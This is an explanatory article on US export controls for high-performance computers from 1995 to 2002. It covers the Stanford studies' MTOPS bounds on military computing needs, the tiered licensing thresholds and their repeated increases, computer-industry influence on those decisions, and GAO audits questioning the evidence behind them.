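| Application | Computer used or planned (MTOPS) | Smallest thought sufficient (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the F-117A | 189 | 0.8 |
| Design of the F-22 | 958 | 189 or 958 |
| One team's design for the Joint Advanced Strike Technology aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Infrared detection of anti-ship missiles, aboard ship | about 13,000 | about 7,400 |
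| Modelling of sound in shallow water | about 21,000 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
| Military weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | over 10,000 |

All three aircraft designs fall below the lower bound of 4,200 MTOPS. According to the study, countries of concern would also have more trouble with the advanced composite materials for stealth aircraft than with the computing.

### Four groups of applications

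Goodman and colleagues sorted military computing into nuclear weapons, code-breaking, conventional weapons and military operations. They found that neither nuclear weapons work nor code-breaking could still justify an export-control threshold.

A personal computer was enough to design a basic nuclear weapon, and workstations of about 1,400 MTOPS could run what the Energy Department called "fairly robust" simulations. More advanced designs required at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from real tests. Without that data, no computer then available was likely to be enough. The most powerful machines mattered to a country that wanted to stay confident in its existing weapons without testing them, but such a country could also choose simpler safety measures that required far less computing.

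The argument against using code-breaking to justify export controls was based on brute-force attacks, in which many cheap computers each try a share of the possible keys. According to this argument, a country with modest aims, such as reading messages in one cipher system of one foreign government, could achieve a good deal this way.

More than two-thirds of the conventional weapons applications covered by the study's data could run on computers below the lower bound. About 5 percent needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, though the study's wording is unclear on whether this means 5 percent of all the applications or of the rest. A smaller number needed at least 10,000 MTOPS.

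The most demanding work involved submarines and underwater sound. To make a submarine quieter, one project simulated how sound travels through its structure. Each run took 10 to 20 hours on a Cray C916, rated at 21,125 MTOPS, and the project needed at least 2,000 runs, or two to five years of continuous computing. On a 4,200-MTOPS machine it would take more than a decade, even if the program ran equally well there. The program did not divide well among many processors, so using many smaller computers would have been little help.

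Military operations had the highest computing requirements. Nearly all the applications examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000. These computers have to keep up with events, and many must also fit into an aircraft or a ship. The F-22 was to carry a pair of computers rated at about 9,000 MTOPS, far more powerful than the Cray its engineers had used to design it.

Many of these figures were forecasts for equipment that did not yet exist. According to the study, few systems operating in 1995 required very powerful computers, but many under development would. The battle-management systems then in service ran on machines of 100 to 1,000 MTOPS. The figures are therefore better evidence of what the American armed forces hoped to do than of how much computing power they, or anyone else, needed.

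### The groups at 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS

On a single scale, the requirements above the lower bound fell into two groups. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included the development of acoustic sensors, the processing of radar images and the infrared detection of anti-ship missiles. The other began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting, unmanned reconnaissance aircraft and simulations of nuclear blasts against shelters. The upper bound for 1995 was therefore about 7,000 MTOPS. A threshold at that level would put very few more applications within reach of uncontrolled computers than a threshold of 4,000 MTOPS.

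This left a usable range, but by the study's forecasts it would not last. The lower bound was expected to reach 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, above the bottom of the lower group, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, above nearly everything in the higher group. Goodman and colleagues suggested that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable computers or would be by 2000. But they expected new applications to appear at the top of the scale, such as a sonar system then in development that would need at least 120,000 MTOPS.

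The applications used to justify the controls had also changed, from nuclear weapons and codes to such things as weather forecasting, for which armed forces use the same basic methods as civilian services. A typical global forecast at a resolution of 120 km ran on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS, but military planners wanted finer detail over small areas, which raised the requirement above 10,000 MTOPS. The study called it unclear whether applications like these justified export controls as strongly as the Cold War ones had, and it did not try to rank them by importance.

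All the minimums came from the experience of American users, who had high standards. One team was developing ways to find submarines without using sound, and its programs ran overnight on a parallel machine rated at 2,000 to 4,600 MTOPS. A cluster of workstations could have run them, but it would have taken up to two weeks and lost some accuracy, which the team considered unacceptable. A navy with no other way to do the work might well accept those drawbacks.

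The authors thought that scientists with poor hardware might sometimes make up for it with better methods, as people often claim, but comparing Russian or Chinese programs with American ones would have been extremely difficult. They wrote that evidence that scientists did so would lower some of the requirements. They acknowledged that their figures reflected "actual practice", and that finding the true minimums would require studying the mathematical structure of each problem and trying different methods and machines.

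### The list of 1998

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer collected many more examples for the follow-up study of 1998. Young (1998), in *HPC Report*, a message about the study to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, describes it as 221 pages long, with brief sketches of about 200 projects. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) says the study identified 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000.

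GAO chose 28,000 as its limit because President Clinton had just made it the licensing threshold for countries such as Russia and China. The count covers 172 military applications that Americans had run on computers rated up to 28,000, including 47 on computers rated above the previous threshold of 20,000. It shows which computers Americans had used, not which applications the new threshold made available to other countries. GAO reports the study's warning that a problem solved on a machine of a given rating might also run on a lower-rated one, and that some higher-rated machines might be unable to solve it.

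The computer a program runs on can overstate or understate how much computing the program needs. A well-funded laboratory runs its programs on its newest computer, including programs that would run on an older one. In 1995 Goodman and his colleagues had found the opposite in battle management, where developers used whatever computers they could get, and these were small for the size of the problem. If most of the 47 applications came from well-funded laboratories, few of them may have needed close to 20,000 MTOPS.

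### Which countries could use the computers

Even a perfect list of American computing requirements would not show whether any country of concern could do the same work. The basic premises of export control require that at least one could. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues thought that public information supported this premise, but they left the full answer to the intelligence agencies and foreign policy officials.

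For the 1998 study, the authors asked the national security agencies which countries could use high-performance computers productively, and for which applications. In a passage that GAO quotes, they reported that they had "received few answers". The government did not seem to be collecting this intelligence systematically, and it knew less about individual foreign users than the export controls required.

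Nuclear weapons were the exception. In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Energy and Defense Departments to assess the risk of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to countries including China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished its study in June 1998. According to GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), which summarises the study, how much a computer helps depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country has good data from relevant tests.

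China stood to gain the most from more powerful computers, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear testing, because it had test data and would have to rely on simulation to go further. Russia had tested so much that computers would add less, though they could help it stay confident in its stockpile. The department also considered personal computers adequate for a country's first, simple weapons.

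India and Pakistan had both set off nuclear devices in May 1998, weeks before the study was complete. The Energy Department thought the new test data might let the two countries make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, though their need for computing had not suddenly grown.

The study was better suited to export control than a list of American projects, because it started from what each country already knew and examined what a computer would add. Its clearest result for India and Pakistan was that they could benefit from computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. That range lay below what the Stanford authors had called uncontrollable three years earlier, so the United States could no longer expect to keep such computers from either country. The result was therefore of little use for setting a threshold.

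There was no comparable work for other kinds of weapons. The Defense Department began its own study in early 1998 and had not finished it by September. When GAO asked how particular countries would use powerful computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons, officials had no information.

The two departments that had commissioned the Stanford study disagreed about how much computers mattered. The Commerce Department told GAO that many military applications ran satisfactorily on low-level computers whose export nobody could control, and that computing power was a secondary consideration for many of them. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare and to weapons of mass destruction. The survey evidence partly supports both views. Fast computers had clearly made American weapons programs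 quicker and cheaper, but this does not show that a country without them would have to abandon its own programs.

The House of Representatives' select committee on technology transfers to China went further than the Energy Department, judging in *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of its report, that China had already been using such machines for nuclear weapons work. It added that to benefit fully from them, China would also need suitable software, weapons test data, the ability to integrate complex systems and reliable production methods.

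### Commodity processors or vector machines

By 2001 the question was what kind of computing military users needed, rather than how much. The American company Cray wanted to sell Japanese vector supercomputers in the United States and asked the Commerce Department to lift the import duty on them. The Defense Department commissioned a quick survey from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government, to find out whether its users still needed vector machines or could use computers built from mass-market microprocessors instead.

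*Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements* (Games, 2001) reports on interviews that Richard Games carried out himself over two weeks in April, in ten areas of military and intelligence work. He rated each area green if machines with ordinary processors provided the capability users needed, yellow if there were significant problems, and red if the problems were serious. He rated nine areas green overall and one, cryptanalysis, red.

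The green ratings hide a large loss of efficiency. Games measured it by sustained processor utilisation, the share of a computer's theoretical speed that a program achieves:

u = F / (t × P)

F is the number of operations the job takes, t is the time in seconds and P is the computer's peak speed in operations per second. Many older programs had reached about 50 percent of peak speed on vector machines but only 10 percent or less on ordinary processors, which spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. In an example from Games, a vector machine with 16 processors of 10 billion operations a second each, working at 50 percent of peak, does 80 billion useful operations a second. A machine with 800 processors of 1 billion each has five times the peak speed but does the same amount of work if it runs at 10 percent. Because the official rating started from peak speed, it was a poor guide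 to which of two different designs was more useful.

The loss of efficiency varied with the job. Programs that predict how an aircraft reflects radar ran at 70 to 80 percent efficiency on both vector machines and ordinary processors. One group that simulated airflow reached 50 percent on vector machines but 2 to 10 percent on ordinary processors, and it was trying to get access to Japanese supercomputers.

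Weather forecasting is the most informative case because it was one of the applications used to define the group at 10,000 MTOPS. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues expected tactical forecasts to keep needing very powerful machines because the work did not divide well among processors. By 2001 the Navy's forecasting centre in Monterey was replacing its Cray C90s with Silicon Graphics machines of 128 and 512 ordinary processors. For one global model, 20 of the new processors did the work of 6 of the old ones. The conversion had taken about three years of difficult programming. Games heard that American forecasters had fallen behind European ones, who could use Japanese vector machines and spend more of their time on meteorology and less on programming.

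These results do not mean that a foreign buyer could do the same work with uncontrolled parts. The computers that Games called commodity machines included large IBM and Silicon Graphics systems, with special links between the processors and support from the manufacturer. Only one group, which assessed foreign missiles, seemed able to meet its needs with a cheap cluster running Linux, a free operating system. The survey did show that military users could give up vector machines if they had the money and programmers to rewrite their software. Games described the sample as small and unscientific, and it left out the Energy Department's weapons laboratories.

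The red rating for cryptanalysis is compatible with the 1995 finding that code-breaking could no longer justify controls, because the two studies considered different work. The 1995 finding was based on brute-force attacks, which cheap separate computers do well. The eight people whom Games interviewed at the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, also did research in which a program jumps unpredictably around an enormous shared memory. Ordinary processors and their links were too slow for this. A Defense Department advisory panel had reached the same conclusion the previous October. Games noted that a limited number of code-breaking programs needed no communication between processors and ran well on commodity machines.

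The 1995 conclusion was therefore too broad. Some code-breaking still depended on specialised computers, which a government had a better chance of controlling. Games interviewed only American users and so could not tell whether any country of concern had the mathematicians to use these computers for code-breaking.

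## How the studies moved the thresholds, 1996 to 2002

President Clinton announced new rules for computer exports on 6 October 1995, about ten weeks after Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had finished the research for their Stanford study. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1995) credits "a careful re-evaluation by the Department of Defense" and does not mention the study. Some of the new thresholds were nevertheless close to the study's figures.

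The new rules took effect in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into four tiers. American companies could now ship any computer to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, without an individual licence. For Tier 2, which included South Korea, Hungary and South Africa, they needed an individual licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, stayed under a near-total embargo.

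Tier 3, which included China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union and the Middle East, had two thresholds. Companies needed a licence to sell a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or to anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For civilian buyers the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS.

The White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, a fact sheet issued with the announcement, gives two reasons for these levels: computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would become widely available within two years, and a significant number of important national security applications needed 10,000 MTOPS or more. The Stanford study had put the lower bound for 1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and the upper bound at 7,000, so the civilian threshold was at the top of the study's range. The fact sheet leaves out the group of military applications that had led the study to set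 its upper bound at 7,000 rather than 10,000.

The military threshold, a figure officials had already considered in 1993, was less than half the study's lower bound. A weapons institute could get around this threshold by having a civilian company buy the computer. The rule worked only if exporters knew who their customers were, which was hard for those that sold through dealers.

### The law of November 1997

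The weakness showed within two years. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 companies exported several of these computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. McLoughlin and Fergusson give two examples. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for its weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, and after two years of negotiations agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States that November.

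Congress responded with a section of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Anyone who wanted to export a computer above an initial threshold of 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The law also required officials to check on the computers after delivery.

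The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. GAO lists three subjects that each report had to cover:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all the militarily significant uses of such computers
- the effect of those uses on American national security

These subjects roughly match the Stanford study's two bounds, foreign supply and military need. Congress had in effect made the study's method a legal requirement, though it did not say how to weigh supply against need.

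According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Report* (1999), Tier 3 countries received 390 computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS in the law's first reporting year. Notices that drew objections became licence applications. In fiscal year 1999, officials approved 23 of these applications, denied 5 and returned 113 without a decision, according to the department's *2000 Foreign Policy Report*.

### Five increases in thirty months

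The Clinton administration had meant the 1996 thresholds to last 18 to 24 months. They lasted three and a half years, and the government then announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002.

| Announced | Tier 3 threshold (MTOPS) | In force | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | January 1996 | 7,000 widely available within two years; important military uses from 10,000 |
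| July 1999 | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | January 2000; August 1999 | Computers of 6,500 or less uncontrollable |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military; 20,000 civilian | August 2000; February 2000 | Computers of up to 12,500 widely available |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | February 2001 | Computers of up to 28,000 widely available |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 | Hardware controls becoming ineffective, above all because of clusters |
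| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | Servers with 32 processors expected on the market |

By 1999 the old thresholds covered ordinary office equipment. The trade journalist Dan Jones pointed out that a Pentium III processor was rated at 1,300 MTOPS, so a workstation with two exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit. At a White House briefing, Commerce Secretary William Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that he said the old rules would have controlled (*Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley*, 1999).

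The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) also changed the argument about military need. The national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computing power that was useful to armed forces and computing power that was not. Without such a line, officials had no upper bound and only the lower bound to guide them.

Officials told GAO that they based the July 1999 thresholds on computers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors, which they expected on the market in July 2000. The White House expected single chips of just over 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. Under the rating formula, four 2,000-MTOPS chips sharing memory rate 2,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 6,500 MTOPS, exactly the military threshold. Eight rate 12,500 MTOPS, slightly above the civilian threshold.

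Officials looked so far ahead partly because, under the 1997 law, an increase in the notification level took six months to come into force. A threshold based on computers already on sale would have been out of date by the time it took effect. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said at the briefing that officials had looked at what every American company would produce over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He also opposed any formula that would raise the threshold automatically, because he wanted people to judge the security effects each time.

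According to GAO, the president's July 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that computers in the newly released range could help with military uses such as advanced aircraft design, submarine-hunting sensors and radar, and that these uses would have justified control if the computers had not been so widely available.

*Export Controls on Computers*, issued by the White House in February 2000, said that ordinary microprocessors were eight times as fast as when the 1995 decision took effect. The civilian threshold rose to 20,000 MTOPS, so civilian buyers in China and Russia could now get computers up to that level without a licence. According to the earlier Stanford study, the government should strictly control the spread of some applications at or above that level.

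Six months later, the August edition of the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) put the increase in microprocessor speed at sixteenfold. Speeds had probably not doubled since February, especially as both fact sheets listed the next chips, of over 5,000 MTOPS, as expected in late 2000. The August decision also ended the separate treatment of military and civilian buyers. Officials had justified the two thresholds on the grounds that eight-processor computers were harder to obtain, assemble and upgrade than four-processor ones. They now thought this difference had disappeared, because processors, circuit boards and operating systems were on sale worldwide.

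The rules for individual chips had already weakened the limit on finished computers. From November 1999, companies could sell general-purpose processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence. Four of these processors sharing memory are rated at 11,375 MTOPS, far above the 6,500 MTOPS that a military buyer could get in one finished computer two months later.

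On 10 January 2001, in its last days in office, the Clinton administration abandoned the method. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) called the networking of computers into large clusters the most important challenge to hardware controls, and concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures" for it. The Stanford study had left clusters out of its lower bound, but the administration now counted them as part of what a buyer could get.

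The administration would have preferred to remove most controls on computer hardware, but the 1997 law required a limit in MTOPS for Tier 3 and Tier 4. It therefore raised the Tier 3 threshold to 85,000 MTOPS and asked Congress to repeal the law's notice and inspection requirements. The fact sheet does not explain why the administration chose 85,000, and the finding that hardware controls no longer worked could not have justified any particular number. The earlier threshold of 28,000 had not yet taken effect, and it would apply for less than a month before the new one replaced it. Congress had cut the waiting period for new thresholds from six months to sixty days.

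The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, came under President George W. Bush, who sent Congress the required report with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Digital Computer Exports* (2001), dated 28 December. According to GAO, the report said that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and would approach that level. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the threshold on the market and on what it believed it could control, not on military applications. GAO found that computers at or below the new threshold met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

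### How the increases compare with the 1995 forecasts

A quantity that grows from P₁ to P₂ in t months has an average doubling time of

T = t × ln 2 / ln(P₂/P₁)

From January 1996 to March 2002, about 73 months, the civilian threshold rose 27-fold, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling every 15 months on average. The military threshold rose 95-fold, from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 11 months on average. Both thresholds stayed the same for a long time and then jumped. The civilian threshold's entire increase came in the 31 months after August 1999, when it doubled about every six and a half months.

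Measured in doublings, roughly half of the growth in the civilian threshold from 1999 to 2002 came from faster chips, and half came from the decision to treat a larger computer as the typical uncontrollable one. The 1999 threshold corresponded to eight processors of almost 2,000 MTOPS each. By the rating formula, the 2002 threshold corresponds to 32 processors of about 7,800 MTOPS each. If officials had still assumed an eight-processor computer, the same faster chips would have given a threshold of about 49,000 MTOPS.

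The 1995 forecasts did fairly well until 2000. The White House expected computers of 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available by late 1997, and the study put the lower bound for that year at 7,600. In July 1999, officials still considered only computers up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable, and they expected computers of 2,000 MTOPS to be available in the tens of thousands only in the coming months. By that standard, both 1997 forecasts were about two years early, though the study had treated machines as uncontrollable when only thousands were in use. The study also forecast a lower bound of more than 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. Officials judged computers of 12,500 MTOPS to be widely available in February 2000 and those of 28,000 in August, so that forecast was at most a few months early. These comparisons rely on official judgements, which are weaker evidence than sales figures.

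After 2000 the threshold rose far above the study's trend. The study's figures imply a lower bound that doubled about every 28 months and would have reached roughly 30,000 MTOPS by early 2002. The actual threshold was more than six times as high. But the two numbers no longer measured the same thing. The study's bound was based on computers that had been on the market for two years, whereas in 2002 the government released from control a class of computer that, GAO found, only one of the ten companies named in the president's report was making that May.

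### The studies, the companies and the decisions

GAO wrote in 1998 that the government had based the 1996 thresholds on the Stanford study, and in testimony the same year called the study "a key element" of the decision. In its catalogue, Georgia Tech describes the study as much of the basis for the changes Clinton announced, and the 1998 follow-up as much of the basis for the 1999 changes. GAO's statements carry more weight, because catalogue entries are promotional and GAO, which criticised the study, had no reason to exaggerate its importance.

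The timing and the numbers both suggest that the study influenced the decision, but other explanations fit them too. Shortly before the announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers* reported that the president's press secretary had suggested a ceiling of 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS and said that officials had not yet decided. The study could have supplied those figures, or it could have given officials a respectable argument for an increase they already wanted. Public documents show what evidence officials had and what reasons they gave, but not how the departments bargained or what the president would have decided without the study. Pressure for some increase was strong in any case, because workstation makers were already selling machines above the old limit.

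The studies' influence on later decisions is clearest in the terms officials used. Defense and Commerce officials told GAO that the analysis behind the July 1999 report used the definitions of "widely available" and "uncontrollable" from the 1995 and 1998 studies. After officials stopped looking for an upper bound, they also kept asking the studies' question of what they could still control.

Computer companies influenced the thresholds throughout. They had supplied much of the Stanford study's market data, so a decision based on the study relied partly on their information. The Commerce Department consulted them through standing advisory committees, and its *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* says industry had "repeatedly urged" it to take better performance into account. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2000), a trade group, said it had urged the administration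 to make the February 2000 increase, which it called a "temporary reprieve".

The companies had a good case for looser rules in 1999, when the rules covered two-processor workstations and games consoles. Podesta estimated that American firms would lose nearly $4 billion in sales over four years if the rules didn't change. The Defense Department also had reason to help the companies, because it bought their products and wanted the American computer industry to remain the strongest in the world.

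The case for 190,000 MTOPS relied much more on what the companies said. GAO traced that decision to an August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. Industry representatives told defense officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take those sales if the threshold stayed where it was. The Commerce Department made no formal study of foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. The other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser export-control forum that had replaced CoCom, still had a control level of 28,000 MTOPS. The increase therefore let American companies sell much more powerful computers without a licence than their foreign competitors could. The National Security Council, which coordinated the decision,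 declined to discuss the president's report with GAO.

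## Audits: whether the evidence supported the conclusions

Between 1998 and 2002 GAO repeatedly examined the reasons for raising the thresholds, and each time found that the evidence did not support the conclusions. Harold Johnson, who presented much of the work to Congress, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in September 1998 that his team had examined how officials made the decision and what information they had. The team had not tried to work out the right threshold, so its findings do not show that the thresholds were wrong.

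### The 1998 audit of the Stanford study

Senator Thad Cochran, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee on proliferation, asked for the first audit after American computers were found in Russian and Chinese weapons institutes. GAO worked on it from August 1997 to June 1998. The auditors interviewed the Stanford authors, read the classified slides that officials had cited to support the 1996 rules, and visited the nuclear weapons laboratories, computer companies and several foreign governments. The National Security Council refused to show them what it had used to make the final decision. Silicon Graphics, the maker of the Challenge, would not meet them while a criminal investigation was under way.

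GAO mainly criticized the study for having no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had not estimated what control would cost, and their limit on the number of machines a company can track was vague, ranging from 200 to several thousand. The auditors said a realistic assessment needed actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison with other ways to extend control, such as altering exported machines so that nobody could upgrade them.

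The authors told the auditors that they had enough information for their theoretical approach. Jeffrey Phillips of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the authors were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable", and had admitted that their finding on machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS did not meet it. This is GAO's account of private conversations, and the senators agreed to ask the authors for a written response. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, defended the study at the same hearing, saying that companies had provided confidential data on sales and competition that the authors could not publish. If so, the conclusion may have had better support than it seemed to, but readers could not check it.

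The missing cut-off mattered a great deal, as the export figures that GAO collected show:

| Rating (MTOPS) | US computers exported, January 1996 to September 1997 |
|---|---|
| 2,000–2,999 | 2,310 |
| 3,000–4,999 | 1,060 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 268 |
| 7,000–9,999 | 157 |
| 10,000 and above | 172 |

If companies can track only 200 machines, even the 329 exported computers above 7,000 MTOPS were too many, but if they can track 3,000 machines, they could have tracked every exported computer above 3,000 MTOPS. The figures are inconclusive because they leave out sales within the United States and processors that owners added later. Still, they suggest that the study's estimate for 1995 was better supported than its forecast that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997.

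Reinsch thought the market was the best evidence, and that by 1998 it looked much as the study had predicted. He told senators that companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and hundreds above that, but he did not say over what period. GAO's table lists only 425 exports between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. Reinsch put exports at roughly half of American production, so his figure of a few thousand for that range looks high unless sales grew very fast in the following year.

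GAO also criticized the study for not assessing what countries of concern could do with the computers, although its sponsors had asked for this. Johnson accepted that the authors could not have done so without information that only the government had. The government had not made the assessment either. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered material on how such countries could use the computers for nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department said that policy makers did not receive it before the decision.

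The Defense Department replied that it had considered the security risks and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. When the auditors asked for the others, they received an intelligence ranking of countries by their general proliferation activity, a technical study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, and material on American military applications that largely overlapped with the Stanford study. Officials also mentioned an internet search but had not kept the results. They could not document why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when the Stanford study described machines twice as powerful as uncontrollable. They said that they had wanted to be conservative and that nobody had taken minutes.

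Reinsch conceded that the administration had asked what it could control before it considered national security. Johnson wanted the opposite order, because there is no point in controlling a computer that poses no risk. The order matters less than whether officials answer both questions. In 1995 they had a documented answer only to the question of what they could control, and the quality of that answer was disputed.

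### The survey of foreign suppliers

GAO also checked whether buyers could get similar computers elsewhere. It used the description of foreign availability in the Export Administration Act of 1979, under which a product is available if a controlled country can get comparable goods from outside the United States, without restriction, in quantities large enough to make American controls ineffective. The auditors met manufacturers in France, Germany and Britain and obtained market data from the three Japanese companies that competed with American ones worldwide.

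Two of the three Japanese companies reported no sales to Tier 3 countries, and the third gave figures only by region. One German company had made several sales of machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. A British company said it could build such machines but had never sold one outside the European Union. Germany and Japan had export controls much like the American ones. China, India and Russia built a few computers of their own. American officials believed these reached 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS at most, though they could not confirm a Chinese announcement of a 13,000-MTOPS machine. The auditors concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

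The Commerce Department objected that several other countries had competing manufacturers, but its evidence came from 1995 studies. GAO had sent people to Singapore, for example, and found no ability to build such machines there.

American manufacturers also told GAO that they had lost no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. But by then they could sell most of these computers to civilian buyers without a licence, so their statement does not show who would have filled the orders under stricter rules. Reinsch predicted that Korean, Taiwanese and European companies would enter the market within 9 to 12 months if Congress or the administration shut American companies out.

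### Fewer licences and incomplete records

After the 1996 rules, applications for licences to export high-performance computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in fiscal year 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. Exports rose from about 300 machines to 3,330. According to GAO, companies shipped almost 96 percent of the machines without an individual licence, including all 77 that went to China and all 19 that went to India between January 1996 and September 1997. The auditors cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change. Processors were getting faster, so many ordinary servers would have passed 2,000 MTOPS in those years under any rules.

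Exporters now had to record the final user of each computer, but some recorded a reseller instead. Officials at one company said it sold to foreign firms that resold the machines to customers it did not know. American officials could visit a computer after delivery, but GAO found that these visits usually confirmed only that the machine was there. Staff at the weapons laboratories said an owner could easily conceal what the computer was being used for. China refused these visits until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them.

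The House select committee on technology transfers to China, known as the Cox Committee, also criticised these checks in its 1999 report. Senator Fred Thompson described its findings in May 2000, at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). He said that the Cox Committee had read the agreement with China and found it wholly inadequate, and that the administration would not release the text because the Chinese government objected. Without the text, the public could not judge whether the criticism was fair. Reinsch had a better opinion of the visits. In 1998 he reported about 66 in Tier 3 countries, all but one satisfactory, and said that inspectors learned more than whether the computer was still in place.

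The poor records weaken the administration's case for relying on exporters to screen their customers. But they also support the Stanford study's conclusion. If a manufacturer did not know who had bought its computers, and an inspector could not tell what the owner did with them, there was some reason to call such machines hard to control.

### Foreign supply or the spread of American machines

Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the conclusion GAO drew from its survey of foreign suppliers was probably fair by the definition in the law, but that it was "the right answer to the wrong question". He wanted to know whether the United States could keep its own computers from a weapons institute when American companies sold them by the thousand in Europe and Asia. His staff had searched the web and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand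 machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. He argued that four or five computers, or maybe ten, would meet many of China's needs, so it did not need an industry that could compete with IBM. He thought a well-funded weapons organisation could secretly obtain nearly anything much below 10,000 MTOPS.

GAO therefore asked whether foreign manufacturers would sell the computers, while the Commerce Department asked whether American computers would reach restricted buyers despite the controls. A control works only if the buyer can get the computers from neither source. GAO's survey is good evidence that buyers mostly could not get them from foreign manufacturers in 1998, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could get American ones. Of the 3,967 American computers in its count, 72 percent went to Western Europe, Japan and the other Tier 1 countries. Foreign officials told GAO that they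 did not enforce American rules on the re-export of computers that had left the United States without a licence, and GAO could not find out whether anyone had improperly resold such computers.

The Commerce Department's test also has a weakness, because the spread of American computers depends partly on what the American government allows. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which agreed with the substance of GAO's report, pointed out that the United States helps to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Officials can therefore release one generation of machines, cite its spread as the reason to release the next, and repeat this indefinitely. Reinsch's websites also proved only that dealers were offering the machines, not that weapons institutes were getting them.

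Neither side knew how many American computers reached forbidden buyers through other countries, which would have settled the argument. Too few diversions were known to estimate the number. Government agencies also gave GAO no evidence that a country of concern had illegally upgraded an exported computer, but they were unlikely to have noticed such an upgrade.

### Terms without a measure

Officials had borrowed the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" from the Stanford studies. In February 2000 GAO testified that neither term appeared in any export control law or regulation, and that the studies discussed them only generally, without measurable criteria. The auditors agreed that powerful computers and components were becoming easier to get. Without such criteria, however, they could not determine whether machines below the new thresholds had become too widespread to control.

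By May 2000 the Commerce Department had defined controllability partly by volume of sales. Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that this was "not a bad standard", but that officials had not applied it. Sales can be counted only after they happen, and officials had based the thresholds on the computers that manufacturers expected to produce. Thompson called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since American companies' production plans would then determine what their government could control.

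Dan Hoydysh, co-chairman of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, blamed the forecasts on the law's six-month wait and the three or more months that talks between departments added. The latest forecast had missed an Apple Macintosh that arrived sooner than expected, and Apple could not sell it through its usual dealers. Hoydysh also disputed the claim that American companies had no foreign rivals, pointing out that four of the ten largest server makers were foreign. He said almost anyone could build the small servers he wanted released from export controls, though not everyone could do so profitably.

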